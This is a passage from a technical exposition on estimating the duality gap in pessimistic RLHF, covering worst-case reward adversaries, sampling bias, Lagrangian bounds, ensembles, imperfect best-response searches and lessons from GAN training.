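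An example from Zhu and colleagues shows the baseline's effect in this formula. Two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so every comparison varies only the second feature. For a policy that always gives the first response, the norm without a baseline is about $1/\sqrt\lambda$, which is 10 for $\lambda=0.01$ and 100 for $\lambda = 0.0001$. If the baseline always gives the second response, $\bar\phi = (0,1)$ and the norm is at most 1.

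The confidence set also limits the length of $\theta$, but the formula leaves out that limit. If $\theta_{\mathrm{worst}}$ exceeds it, the formula's worst case is too low.

### Sampling makes the penalty too large

A developer has to estimate $\bar\phi$ by averaging $n$ sampled pairs of responses, and the noise in this average makes the norm longer. If $S$ is the covariance of a single pair's feature difference, the estimate $\bar\phi_n$ satisfies

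$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar\phi_n\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2 = \|\bar\phi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}S)}{n}.$$

The estimated norm itself is also too large on average, by Jensen's inequality. If the sampled pairs vary about as much as the comparisons do, the trace is roughly the number of features. With 4,096 features and 1,000 pairs, a policy identical to the baseline has a true norm of 0 and an estimated norm of about 2.

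The estimated penalty is too large on average because the adversary chooses its parameter using the same samples that then measure the payoff, so it fits their noise. To prevent this, the developer can split the samples, compute $\theta_{\mathrm{worst}}$ from one half, and evaluate its margin on the other. The second half is independent of the choice, so the expected result is the true margin of a parameter inside the ellipsoid. That margin cannot be below the true worst case, so the estimated penalty is now too small on average.

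The table gives approximate averages for a true norm of 1 and 4,096 features.

| Total pairs | Norm from all pairs | Norm implied by split samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.75 | 0.44 |
| 20,000 | 1.10 | 0.84 |
| 200,000 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

The two estimates bracket the penalty, but the bracket is wide for small samples. A more precise method for the ellipsoid uses the averages from the two halves, $\bar\phi_1$ and $\bar\phi_2$. The product $\bar\phi_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi_2$ is an unbiased estimate of the squared norm because the two halves have independent noise. With 2,000 pairs in total, its standard deviation in this example is only about 0.08. This method requires the closed-form penalty, whereas splitting works for any adversary.

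### The last layer of a neural reward model

A neural reward model computes its score in a final linear step, multiplying the last layer's output $e(x,a)$ by a weight vector. In AdvPO, Zhang and colleagues freeze the rest of the network, treat $e(x,a)$ as the features and let the adversary change only the final weights. The worst case then has the formula above, and the developer can invert the matrix once and reuse the inverse.

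They argue that pretraining on large amounts of text makes the features general, while the final weights depend entirely on the preference data. Their formal bound assumes an infinitely wide network and includes a constant that the method drops. They also tested the uncertainty estimate by comparing a learned reward with a larger "true" one during training. The estimated uncertainty rose as the two rewards diverged, so the last layer contains useful information about where the reward is wrong.

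Zhang and colleagues build their matrix from the features of individual responses, $\lambda I + \sum e e^\top$, instead of the differences between compared responses. This works for training but is less suitable for measuring a gap. Suppose every response in the data is in formal English. No comparison then shows how much annotators value formality, but the matrix has a large entry for it because every response has that feature. A policy that switches to informal English would get a small penalty even though the data contain no evidence about the switch. Using the difference matrix $\Sigma$ avoids this.

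The other choice is the radius, which in theory follows from the desired confidence level. Zhang and colleagues could not determine it in advance, so they tried squared radii of 1, 5, 10 and 15 and picked the value that stabilised the uncertainty late in training and gave the best validation reward. The penalty is proportional to the radius, so raising the squared radius from 1 to 15 multiplies the penalty by about 3.9. A gap based on a tuned radius is still usable for ranking policies, but its size has no statistical meaning.

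*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) penalizes a response by how far its features lie from those of the reference model's responses, using the same kind of inverse-covariance norm, and proves that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective. The covariance is computed from the reference model's responses rather than from the comparisons annotators made, so a response can look safe because it is common among them.

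### One reward for the whole policy

The payoff in the duality gap uses a single reward function for all prompts and responses. Many pessimistic methods instead lower each response's score according to its uncertainty, which amounts to letting the adversary use a different reward function for each response.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a soft version of this penalty. It describes the uncertainty about one response's reward by a distribution $p$. The adversary may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$ but pays $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)$ for doing so, and the resulting score is

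$$\tilde r(x,a) = -\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big],$$

which is never above the mean. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and $\tau=0.5$, the score is 0.28. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) computes a lower confidence bound for each of $N$ candidate responses and returns the one with the highest bound. This is a sensible way to choose among individual responses, but it does not measure a policy's worst-case payoff.

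For linear rewards, Zhang and colleagues prove that separate penalties are at least as pessimistic. If $g = \phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)$ is the feature difference for one pair, the triangle inequality gives

$$\rho\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[g]\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} \;\le\; \rho\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The left side is the whole-policy penalty, where differences in opposite directions cancel. If the policy is more formal than the baseline on half the prompts and equally less formal on the other half, no single weight on formality can penalize it on both halves. The right side counts both halves in full. With 4,096 features, the norm of a single pair's difference is typically about 64, even if the norm of the average difference is 1, so using the right side could make the reward-side gap far too large.

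Ji, Kulkarni et al. (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, call the two approaches "pointwise" and "on-average" pessimism and use the second. They class the methods of Zhu et al. and Zhan et al. as pointwise, but both methods choose one reward function for the whole policy.

An overly pessimistic worst case still gives a valid upper bound on exploitability, provided the penalty applies to each pair's score difference. Penalising the policy's and the baseline's scores separately can make the bound invalid. In the two-member game, where $\theta$ is 0.2 or 0.8, the lowest reward for each response is 0.2. A policy that always answers $a$ then appears to have a margin of 0 over the uniform baseline, but its true margin at $\theta = 0.2$ is −0.3.

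### Fine-tuning a neural adversary

If the whole reward network can change, there is no formula for the worst case, and Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly implementable. In practice, the developer can instead fine-tune a copy of the reward model to lower the margin while keeping its data loss within the threshold. This is easier than adversarial training because the policy is frozen, so the developer can sample all responses in advance.

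```
input:  frozen policy π̂, baseline π_base, comparisons D,
        limit = L_D(r_MLE) + ζ/N, step sizes α and κ

draw prompts x with responses a from π̂ and b from π_base
split these response pairs into a search set and a test set
r ← copy of r_MLE;  μ ← initial multiplier;  candidates ← { r_MLE }

for t = 1, ..., T:
    g ← average of [ ∇r(x,a) − ∇r(x,b) ] on a search batch
        + μ · ∇L_B(r) on a batch B of comparisons
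    r ← r − α · g
    at regular intervals:
        compute L_D(r) on all comparisons
        if L_D(r) ≤ limit:  add a copy of r to candidates
        μ ← max( 0, μ + κ · (L_D(r) − limit) )

r_adv ← candidate with the lowest margin on the search set
return the margin of r_adv on the test set − β KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)
```

The separate test set matters more here than for linear rewards because a large network can memorise the sampled responses and give them low scores without lowering its scores for new responses from the same policy. If $\hat r$ is in the confidence set, it should be a candidate too, since it may be a stronger adversary than any reward the search finds.

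The multiplier $\mu$, which sets the price of a worse fit, corresponds to $1/\eta$ in the penalised training objective. At the solution, $\mu$ is the rate at which the worst-case payoff falls when the permitted loss rises. For the ellipsoid with slack $s=\zeta/N$, the penalty is $\sqrt{2s}\,\|\bar\phi\|_{H^{-1}}$, so

$$\mu = \frac{\|\bar\phi\|_{H^{-1}}}{\sqrt{2s}} = \|\bar\phi\|_{H^{-1}}\sqrt{\frac{N}{2\zeta}}.$$

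With ten features, $N=50{,}000$ comparisons, $\zeta = 10$ and a norm of 15, the slack is 0.0002, the penalty is 0.3 and the multiplier is 750. The multiplier grows with $\sqrt N$, the same rate that Ji and colleagues need for their convergence proof. They found that such large weights can make training numerically unstable, so they used a weight of 1 and passed the adversary's margin through a log-sigmoid, which flattens once the baseline scores well above the policy. A developer can also use the log-sigmoid in the search, but has to report the resulting reward's margin without it.

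Xu and colleagues used a weight of 10 and fine-tuned the reward for one epoch with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-8}$. They prove that an exact minimiser of the penalised objective has the lowest margin among all rewards with the same or lower loss. They also report that the fine-tuned reward's loss was as low as the original's, and take this as support for the claim that it is the most pessimistic reward that fits the data well. However, a short run with such small steps may have stopped near its starting point. An unchanged loss shows that the reward is still in the confidence set, but also that the adversary has not used the slack in the loss constraint. For linear rewards with a nonzero $\bar\phi$, the worst-case reward's loss is always at the limit the set allows.

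### When the adversary breaks the constraint

A reward in the confidence set can never have a payoff below the worst case, however badly the search went. A reward outside the set can, and then the reward-side gap may be too large. Let $W(s)$ be the lowest payoff when the slack is $s$. If the reward class is convex, $W$ is convex too, so exceeding the permitted loss by $v$ gives

$$W(s+v) \ge W(s) - \mu v.$$

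The error is therefore at most the multiplier times the violation, and close to this bound when the violation is small. In the example, the bound shows that a violation of 0.0001 could lower the payoff by at most 0.075. The exact figure is $0.3(\sqrt{1.5}-1) = 0.067$, more than a fifth of the true penalty. A change in loss this small would be invisible on a training curve.

The feasibility check therefore needs the loss on all the comparisons, since a batch is far too noisy to detect a difference of 0.0001. Low-precision arithmetic can also hide a difference this small. The threshold depends on $r_{\mathrm{MLE}}$, which developers often get by stopping training early to avoid overfitting. If the adversary's loss falls below that of $r_{\mathrm{MLE}}$, then $r_{\mathrm{MLE}}$ was not the best fit, and the developer has to lower the threshold.

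The developer can still use a reward that violates the constraint by averaging its scores with those of $r_{\mathrm{MLE}}$, giving the violating reward the largest weight that keeps the loss within the limit. The loss is convex in the scores, so some positive weight always works. In the example, a weight of 0.816 reduces the penalty from 0.367 to the correct 0.300. With neural rewards, the average may not correspond to any single network in the class, so it belongs to a slightly larger confidence set than the original one.

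### A bound from the Lagrangian

Fine-tuning approaches the worst-case payoff from above. The same penalised objective can also provide a bound from below. For any $\mu\ge0$, define

$$G(\mu) = \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{J(\hat\pi,r) + \mu\big[L_D(r) - L_D(r_{\mathrm{MLE}}) - \zeta/N\big]\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the whole reward class, including rewards that fit the data badly. For a reward in $C$, the square bracket is zero or negative, so the objective is no higher than $J(\hat\pi,r)$. Minimising over the larger class $\mathcal R$ can only lower it further. Hence

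$$G(\mu) \le \min_{r\in C}J(\hat\pi,r),$$

and using $G(\mu)$ in place of the worst-case payoff gives a reward-side gap that is too large or exactly right, never too small.

The best bound comes from the $\mu$ that maximises $G$. For the ellipsoid, $G(\mu)$ equals the payoff under $r_{\mathrm{MLE}}$ minus a deduction of $\|\bar\phi\|_{H^{-1}}^2/(2\mu) + \mu s$. At $\mu=750$ the deduction is 0.30, which matches the true penalty. At half or twice that multiplier it is 0.375, so even a rough choice gives a useful bound. The best bound is exact in this case because the problem is convex, and Zhang and colleagues also use convexity to derive their formula. With a non-convex reward class, there can be a gap between the bound and the true worst-case payoff that no multiplier removes.

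The guarantee requires the global minimum over $\mathcal R$. Suppose the search fails and returns $r_{\mathrm{MLE}}$. With $\mu=750$, the computed value is the payoff under $r_{\mathrm{MLE}}$ minus 0.15 ($750\times0.0002$). The true worst case is 0.15 lower than this, so the computed value is not a lower bound. Any search that misses the global minimum makes the computed value too high, and with gradient descent on a neural network, we cannot tell by how much.

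If the adversary can only change the last layer, the problem is convex in the final weights, and standard methods can solve it to any accuracy. This gives a valid bound without the ellipsoid approximation, but only for rewards that share the frozen features. For a full network with rewards between 0 and $R$, a cruder bound always holds. The margin is at least $-R$ times the total variation distance between policy and baseline, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of responses. A trained policy usually writes different text from the baseline, so this distance is often close to 1 and the bound is close to $-R$.

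### Ensembles as a finite confidence set

With an ensemble of reward models, the adversary can only choose one member. The developer computes each member's average margin on the same response pairs and takes the lowest average. The developer has to average before taking the minimum, because taking the lowest score for each response would be per-response pessimism again.

Per-prompt constants cancel in the margins, so the members need no common scale. Methods that compare raw scores have to adjust them first, because otherwise the lowest score might just come from the member with the lowest constant. Barla and colleagues subtract each member's average score on held-out responses to the same prompt.

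A finite set with only a few members can easily miss the worst reward, although its lack of convexity does not affect a fixed policy's worst case. In the earlier game with $\theta$ between 0.2 and 0.8, an ensemble containing only 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 gives the policy $p=0.7$ a worst-case payoff of 0.379 instead of 0.339. The reward-side gap at $\hat\theta = 0.6$ is then estimated as 0.120 instead of 0.160.

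An ensemble captures less of the penalty when there are more features. In the ten-feature example, suppose the members are independent draws from the statistical uncertainty around the best fit. The worst case over the confidence set is about 4.5 standard deviations below the mean payoff, but the lowest of five draws is on average only 1.2 below it. A five-member ensemble would therefore capture about a quarter of the penalty, and even 1,000 members would capture only 72%. Real ensembles may do worse, because members trained from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons can share the same errors.

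Zhang and colleagues compared ensembles of 3-billion-parameter models with their last-layer estimate from a single 7-billion-parameter model. On the summarisation data, disagreement among three smaller models did not rise steadily with the error in the reward, and using five did not fix this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller models were too weak to capture the preferences well.

An ensemble can also make the worst case too low by including a member that fits the full dataset too poorly to belong to the confidence set. This may happen when a member learned from only part of the data, as in Barla and colleagues' method. The developer should therefore check every member's loss against the threshold. The members that pass are good starting points for fine-tuning, because they already differ from $r_{\mathrm{MLE}}$ in ways that the data allow.

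## How errors in either best response bias the estimate

Neither search is likely to find an exact best response. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy that a developer finds against the frozen reward $\hat r$, and $\tilde r$ the reward that the developer finds against the frozen policy $\hat\pi$. Putting both into the definition of the gap gives the estimate

$$\hat G = \hat J(\tilde\pi, \hat r) - \hat J(\hat\pi, \tilde r),$$

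where $\hat J$ is an average payoff over sampled prompts and responses. Some mistakes lower this estimate and others raise it.

### Weak searches make the gap look smaller

Suppose that $\tilde r$ lies in the confidence set $C$ and that the developer evaluates both candidates on fresh samples, which played no part in finding them. Each average is then an unbiased estimate of the candidate's payoff, so the expected value of $\hat G$ is $J(\tilde\pi,\hat r) - J(\hat\pi,\tilde r)$. Adding and subtracting the two best-response payoffs gives

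$$\mathbb{E}[\hat G] = \mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi,\hat r) - \underbrace{\Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\hat r) - J(\tilde\pi,\hat r)\Big]}_{\text{policy shortfall } s_\pi \,\ge\, 0} - \underbrace{\Big[J(\hat\pi,\tilde r) - \min_{r'\in C}J(\hat\pi,r')\Big]}_{\text{reward shortfall } s_r \,\ge\, 0}.$$

Neither shortfall can be negative, because the maximum is taken over a set of policies that includes $\tilde\pi$ and the minimum over a set of rewards that includes $\tilde r$. A weak search on either side therefore always makes training look closer to convergence than it is, and if both searches are weak, their errors add rather than cancel.

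Grnarova and colleagues derive a similar result for GANs. If each search comes within $\varepsilon$ of its optimum, the estimate can fall at most $2\varepsilon$ below the divergence between real and generated data. In the pessimistic game, the exploitability of $\hat\pi$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[\hat G] + s_\pi + s_r$. The estimate alone is therefore not an upper bound, and the developer usually doesn't know the shortfalls $s_\pi$ and $s_r$.

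There is good evidence that the policy shortfall can be substantial. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest reward any policy can earn at a given divergence from the base model. On a safety task and a summarisation task, policies trained with PPO and with GRPO, a related algorithm, stayed well below this limit, while returning the best of $N$ samples came close to it. The estimate uses base-model samples, which tend to miss rare responses with very high rewards, so the real shortfall may be larger.

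### Errors that make the gap look larger

A reward outside $C$ can give the frozen policy a payoff below its true worst case, and even a violation too small to see on a training curve can bias the estimate.

A mismatch in sampling settings can have a similar effect on the policy side. Suppose the developer samples responses from a low-temperature distribution $q$ but computes the KL penalty with the probabilities of $\tilde\pi$. The average is then the payoff of $q$ plus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\tilde\pi)$, which can exceed the payoff of any policy.

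The other common upward error comes from evaluating a candidate on the samples used to find it. Operations researchers have studied this in stochastic programming, where a planner tries to minimise an expected cost but can only sample the random events that determine it. Mak, Morton and Wood prove in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (1999) that the lowest average cost on a sample is, in expectation, at most the true minimum.

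The proof carries over directly to the reward search. Let $W$ be the true worst-case payoff of $\hat\pi$ and $r^*$ a reward that attains it. Let $\hat J_n(r)$ be the payoff of $\hat\pi$ under $r$ on $n$ sampled response pairs, and $r_n$ the reward in $C$ that minimises $\hat J_n$. Since $r_n$ is the minimiser on this sample, $\hat J_n(r_n) \le \hat J_n(r^*)$, and the right-hand side has expected value $W$. If $\hat J'$ is an average over fresh samples, then $\hat J'(r_n)$ has the same expected value as the true payoff under $r_n$, which cannot be below $W$. Hence

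$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat J_n(r_n)\big] \;\le\; W \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat J'(r_n)\big].$$

On average, the in-sample payoff overestimates the gap and the held-out payoff underestimates it, so the true gap lies between the two averages, as in the earlier example with linear rewards.

Mak and colleagues also prove that the in-sample bound never gets worse on average as the sample grows. An average over $n+1$ samples is the mean of the $n+1$ averages that each leave out one sample. The minimum of that mean is at least the mean of the separate minima, because minimizing the mean requires one decision for all the averages, while the separate minima can each use a different decision.

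The left half of the bracket requires the global minimum of $\hat J_n$ over a fixed set $C$, which fine-tuning a neural reward model is not guaranteed to find. Optimism from fitting the sample lowers the model's in-sample payoff, while the search shortfall raises it, so the payoff may lie on either side of $W$. The held-out half still holds because it requires only that the reward belong to $C$.

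Reusing training prompts is less of a problem for the policy best response than for the reward best response. The policy's best-response value is an average over prompts, and no policy's expected payoff on a prompt can exceed the best value for that prompt, even if the policy trained on it. Evaluating $\tilde\pi$ on its training prompts therefore cannot push the expected estimate above the true value, as long as the responses are new. The reward adversary has no such per-prompt limit because the data constraint applies to its scores as a whole, so it can concentrate its changes on the prompts that happen to be most damaging in the sample. For both best responses, the prompts should be new to the adversarial training run, since that run produced $\hat\pi$ and $\hat r$.

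### Choosing among several candidates

A developer who runs several searches and keeps the best result faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose 20 candidate rewards all give the frozen policy the same true payoff, and the developer measures each payoff with independent errors and a standard error of 0.02. The lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 0.037 too low on average.

*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) analyses this choice for a finite set of options. The highest sample average overestimates the highest true mean, while selecting on one sample and evaluating on another underestimates it whenever it might select an inferior option. Van Hasselt cites an experiment on a classifier whose true error rate was 50%. Reporting the best score among many settings gave an estimate of 41.7%, and nested cross-validation, which separates selection from evaluation,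 gave 54.2%.

No estimator is unbiased for every set of options, and van Hasselt shows that the held-out error can be larger than the in-sample error. So splitting the samples makes the sign of the error predictable but does not always make the error smaller.

Held-out evaluation predictably biases the estimated gap downward, which is a problem for a cautious developer who wants to show that the gap is small. Holding out data usually guards against claiming too much, as when reporting a classifier's accuracy, but here it can make the result look better than it is. Sample splitting is still the right default for neural rewards, because the in-sample estimate is not a bound when the search is incomplete. However, a small held-out estimate needs other support.

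### The two-response game with imperfect searches

The earlier game shows how large these errors can be. The frozen policy answers $a$ with probability 0.7, the frozen reward has $\theta = 0.6$, and the confidence set runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The true gap is 0.171, and the policy's exploitability is 0.161. In the table, "unimproved" means the policy search returned the frozen policy.

| Policy search | Reward search ends at | Payoff of $\tilde\pi$ | Payoff of $\hat\pi$ | Estimated gap | Error |
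|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\theta = 0.2$ (exact) | 0.510 | 0.339 | 0.171 | 0 |
| Exact | $\theta = 0.4$ (too early) | 0.510 | 0.419 | 0.091 | −0.080 |
| Exact | $\theta = 0.1$ (outside $C$) | 0.510 | 0.299 | 0.211 | +0.040 |
| Unimproved | $\theta = 0.4$ (too early) | 0.499 | 0.419 | 0.080 | −0.091 |
| Unimproved | $\theta = 0.172$ (outside $C$) | 0.499 | 0.328 | 0.171 | 0 |
| Unimproved | $\theta = 0.6$ (unimproved) | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0 | −0.171 |

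Stopping the reward search at $\theta = 0.4$ halves the estimate and puts it well below the exploitability that the gap should bound. If neither search makes any progress, the estimate is zero, as it would be at a perfect equilibrium.

When the policy search fails and the reward search ends slightly outside $C$, the two errors cancel and the estimate is correct to three decimals. A developer could not detect either error from the total alone. Fixing only the policy search would raise the estimate to 0.182, and fixing only the constraint would lower it to 0.160. Because fixing one error can make the estimate less accurate, each error needs its own check.

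### Why equal search budgets can still mislead

The shortfall depends on the frozen pair as well as on the search budget, so it can differ between checkpoints even at a fixed budget. Unlike a constant shortfall, this can make the estimates rank checkpoints incorrectly.

Suppose that, in the same game, the policy search is exact but the reward search has only enough steps to move $\theta$ by 0.2. At an early checkpoint with $p = 0.7$ and $\hat\theta = 0.4$, the reward search reaches the worst case at $\theta = 0.2$, and the estimate equals the true gap of 0.171. At a later checkpoint with $p = 0.8$ and $\hat\theta = 0.6$, it reaches only $\theta = 0.4$. The true gap has risen to 0.286, but the estimate has fallen to 0.166. The developer would see a slight improvement even though the policy's exploitability had grown from 0.161 to 0.276.

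Training can produce this pattern systematically. The best-response searches often start from the frozen pair and use the same gradient methods as training. A run tends to stop changing where those methods no longer make progress, so a similar search started there will find little improvement.

*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020) identifies an extreme case, in which gradients vanish at a point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose the payoff is $d\,(p-\tfrac12)$ and a reward network computes $d$ as the product of two weights, $uv$. At $u = v = 0$, both gradients are zero because changing either weight alone leaves $d$ at 0. A reward search that starts there never moves, so it estimates the reward-side gap as 0 for every policy, although the true value is 0.4 for $p = 0.9$. A small random change to the weights before the search almost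 always prevents this. Sidheekh and colleagues add this change because searches without it gave near-zero gaps for some GANs that had diverged.

Grnarova and colleagues are more optimistic about equal budgets. They ranked five small GANs at four search budgets and got the same order each time. This is encouraging, but two of the five had failed so badly that their estimates were above 10, while the others were below 0.1. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the order would stay the same for checkpoints of similar quality from one run.

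A falling estimate is ambiguous for the same reason. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. A learned exploiter won about 1.0 units per round against a very early checkpoint, but only about 0.25 against later ones. Both scores are lower bounds on what an ideal exploiter could win. The program probably improved, but some of the drop could have occurred because its remaining weaknesses were harder for this exploiter to learn.

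### A procedure for estimating the gap

The procedure below controls the errors that a developer can control and exposes some of the others.

```
input:  frozen pair (π̂, r̂), reference policy π_ref, comparisons D,
        loss limit that defines C, search budgets B1 < B2 < B3

check that L_D(r̂) ≤ limit
draw three disjoint prompt sets: search, selection, test

for each budget B:
    policies ← π̂, plus policies trained against r̂
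               starting from π̂ and from π_ref
    rewards  ← r̂ and r_MLE, plus rewards trained against π̂
               starting from r̂, from r̂ with added noise, and from r_MLE
    drop every reward whose loss on all of D exceeds the limit

    π̃ ← policy with the highest payoff against r̂ on the selection set
    r̃ ← reward with the lowest payoff for π̂ on the selection set

    on the test set, with new responses:
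        policy side ← J(π̃, r̂) − J(π̂, r̂)
        reward side ← J(π̂, r̂) − J(π̂, r̃)

report both sides, with standard errors, at every budget
```

Grnarova and colleagues also use three disjoint datasets to train the GAN, find the best responses and measure the gap, respectively. In pessimistic RLHF, however, training and evaluation must use the same comparisons $D$, because $D$ defines the confidence set and changing it would change the game.

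Starting the search from several points guards against it stalling near the frozen pair, and varying the search method can matter as much. Timbers and colleagues tried two search methods on three simple poker policies. Each method missed about a third of the true value for one of the policies, but the better result for each policy was always at least 98.9% of the true value. On the policy side, adding best-of-$N$ sampling takes little compute. It makes no response more than $N$ times as likely as under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so its KL penalty is at most $\beta\log N$, and subtracting that amount from its average reward gives a lower bound on the best-response value.

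Running the search at several budgets shows whether the estimate is still growing. If doubling the budget raises it noticeably, the smaller search was inadequate and the larger one may be too. A flat curve suggests the search was adequate but is less conclusive, because the curve is also flat when the search stalls or never samples a rare exploit.

Reporting the two sides separately shows where the gap comes from and can reveal a clearly negative estimate on one side even when the total looks reasonable. Small negative values can arise from sampling noise, and replacing them with zero would bias an average over checkpoints upwards.

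The developer should use the same test prompts and, where possible, the same responses for both payoffs in a difference. On the reward side, this cancels the KL penalty of $\hat\pi$ exactly and removes much of the noise in the scores. Mak and colleagues found that, on four planning problems, equally narrow intervals would have required 17 to 4,100 times as many independent samples.

### Testing the search on a known gap

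In small games, researchers can compare a search's result with the exact best response. *NashDreamer* (2026), for example, computes every best response by dynamic programming over the full game tree, without sampling. A language model has too many possible responses for this, but a developer can test the search on a reward constructed so that its best response is known in advance.

Take any trained policy $\pi_1$ and define the test reward

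$$r_{\mathrm{test}}(x,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}.$$

$\pi_1$ is optimal against this reward by the closed form for the best response. Without the baseline, its payoff is 0, and the reference policy's payoff is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_1)$. The true policy-side gap of the reference policy is therefore $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_1)$, which the developer can estimate by sampling from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A search that starts from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, without access to $\pi_1$, should recover nearly all of this gap. To test the search on rare exploits, the developer can choose a $\pi_1$ that often gives a response that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ almost never writes.

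The developer can test the reward-side search by restricting the adversary to the last layer, where the problem is convex, and comparing the fine-tuning procedure with an exact solver. A search that fails this test will not do better when the whole network can change. Passing is less conclusive, because the full problem is harder and the share of the optimum that a search recovers varies from one frozen policy to another.

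### From a single number to an interval

An upper bound on the gap needs an upper bound on the best-response value and a lower bound on the worst-case payoff. For the policy side, Zhao and colleagues provide an upper bound that requires an exact sample from the best response. For the reward side, the Lagrangian bound gives a valid lower bound if the developer can solve the penalised problem globally. The in-sample minimum works under the same condition, but it is a lower bound only on average, so it needs a confidence interval. Mak and colleagues construct one by solving the sampled problem on 30 separate batches, which is practical for a last-layer adversary but takes a lot of compute for a full reward model. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2005) reviews this approach and justifies an alternative that takes less compute.

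Even crude bounds can be informative. Suppose that in the two-response game the policy search fails and the reward search stops at $\theta = 0.4$, giving an estimate of 0.080. The average reward of the best response, without its KL penalty, gives an upper bound of 0.520 on the best-response value. If the developer knows only that $\theta$ cannot be below 0, the worst-case payoff is at least 0.259. The gap therefore lies between 0.080 and 0.261, and the exploitability is at most 0.261. The interval is wide because the searches and the bounds are poor, and a reader given only the estimate of 0.080 would not see this.

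The table lists what a developer can claim from each number, allowing for sampling error and assuming that $\hat r$ and $\tilde r$ are both in $C$.

| Reported number | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Policy-side estimate | Some policy gains at least this much over $\hat\pi$ against $\hat r$ |
| Reward-side estimate | Some reward that fits the data lowers the payoff of $\hat\pi$ by at least this much |
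| Sum of the two sides | The duality gap is at least this large; exploitability may be higher or lower |
| Payoff of $\hat\pi$ under $\tilde r$ | The worst-case payoff of $\hat\pi$ is no higher than this |
| Upper bound on the best-response value minus lower bound on the worst-case payoff | Neither the gap nor the exploitability exceeds this |
| Change in the estimate between checkpoints | The true gap changed in the same direction, if the two intervals do not overlap |

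A developer can also prove that a policy is exploitable without finding any exact best response. The baseline policy has a margin of 0 over itself, so it earns $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ under every reward. The pessimistic value $V^*$ is at least that high, which gives

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - J(\hat\pi,\tilde r).$$

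If the baseline is the reference policy, the KL term is zero, and any reward in $C$ that gives $\hat\pi$ a negative payoff proves that $\hat\pi$ does worse in the worst case than the model that training started from. In the two-response game, subtracting the uniform baseline turns the payoff of 0.419 at $\theta = 0.4$ into −0.081. So even the reward search that stopped too early gives a lower bound of 0.081 on exploitability, about half the true value.

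## What duality-gap estimates showed in GAN training

Much of the practical experience with estimated duality gaps comes from GANs. For each sample it receives, the discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that the sample is real and not the work of the generator $G$. The discriminator maximises and the generator minimises the payoff

$$M(G, D) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\log(1 - D(x))\big],$$

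where $p$ is the distribution of the real data and $q$ that of the generator's output.

### The method and its guarantee

In *Evaluating GANs via Duality* (2018), Grnarova, Levy and colleagues proposed estimating a GAN's duality gap with two auxiliary networks. They published a longer version at NeurIPS 2019 as *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*. The auxiliary networks start as copies of the current generator and discriminator (a "warm start"). Each copy trains against its frozen opponent for a fixed number of steps, for example 400 on images of handwritten digits. The estimate is the frozen generator's payoff against the trained discriminator copy, minus the trained generator copy's payoff against the frozen discriminator. Training the GAN, training the copies and measuring the gap each use a separate part of the data.

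Their main theorem says that the true gap is at least the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p$ and $q$, a measure of distance that is zero when the two distributions are equal and never exceeds $\log 2$. The proof bounds the two payoffs separately. If the discriminator can be any function, its best response to $q$ is $p/(p+q)$, and the resulting payoff is

$$\max_{D'} M(G, D') = -\log 2 + \mathrm{JSD}(p, q).$$

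If a generator reproduces the real data exactly, the payoff against the frozen discriminator at each point $x$ is the average of $\log D(x)$ and $\log(1-D(x))$. This average is at most $-\log 2$, the value it reaches at $D(x) = \tfrac12$. The best-response generator achieves a payoff at least as low, so $\min_{G'} M(G', D) \le -\log 2$. Subtracting gives $\mathrm{Gap} \ge \mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$. If each of the two searches is off by up to $\varepsilon$, this bound drops by $2\varepsilon$.

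The theorem gives no upper bound on the gap of a good generator. Suppose the generator is perfect and the frozen discriminator outputs ½ on all real data but 0.999 in some region that contains no real data. A second generator that puts all its samples in that region lowers the payoff to −3.80, so the perfect generator has a gap of 3.1. A reviewer of the NeurIPS paper by Grnarova and colleagues asked for an upper bound and called the approximation "rather ad hoc" because it was unclear how close it was to the real gap.

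### Stable and unstable runs

Grnarova and colleagues first tested the estimate on two-dimensional data, where they could count a generator's failures directly. They used three datasets, with 8 clusters in a ring, 20 along a spiral and 25 on a grid. They trained the same small networks with learning rates that made training either stable or unstable.

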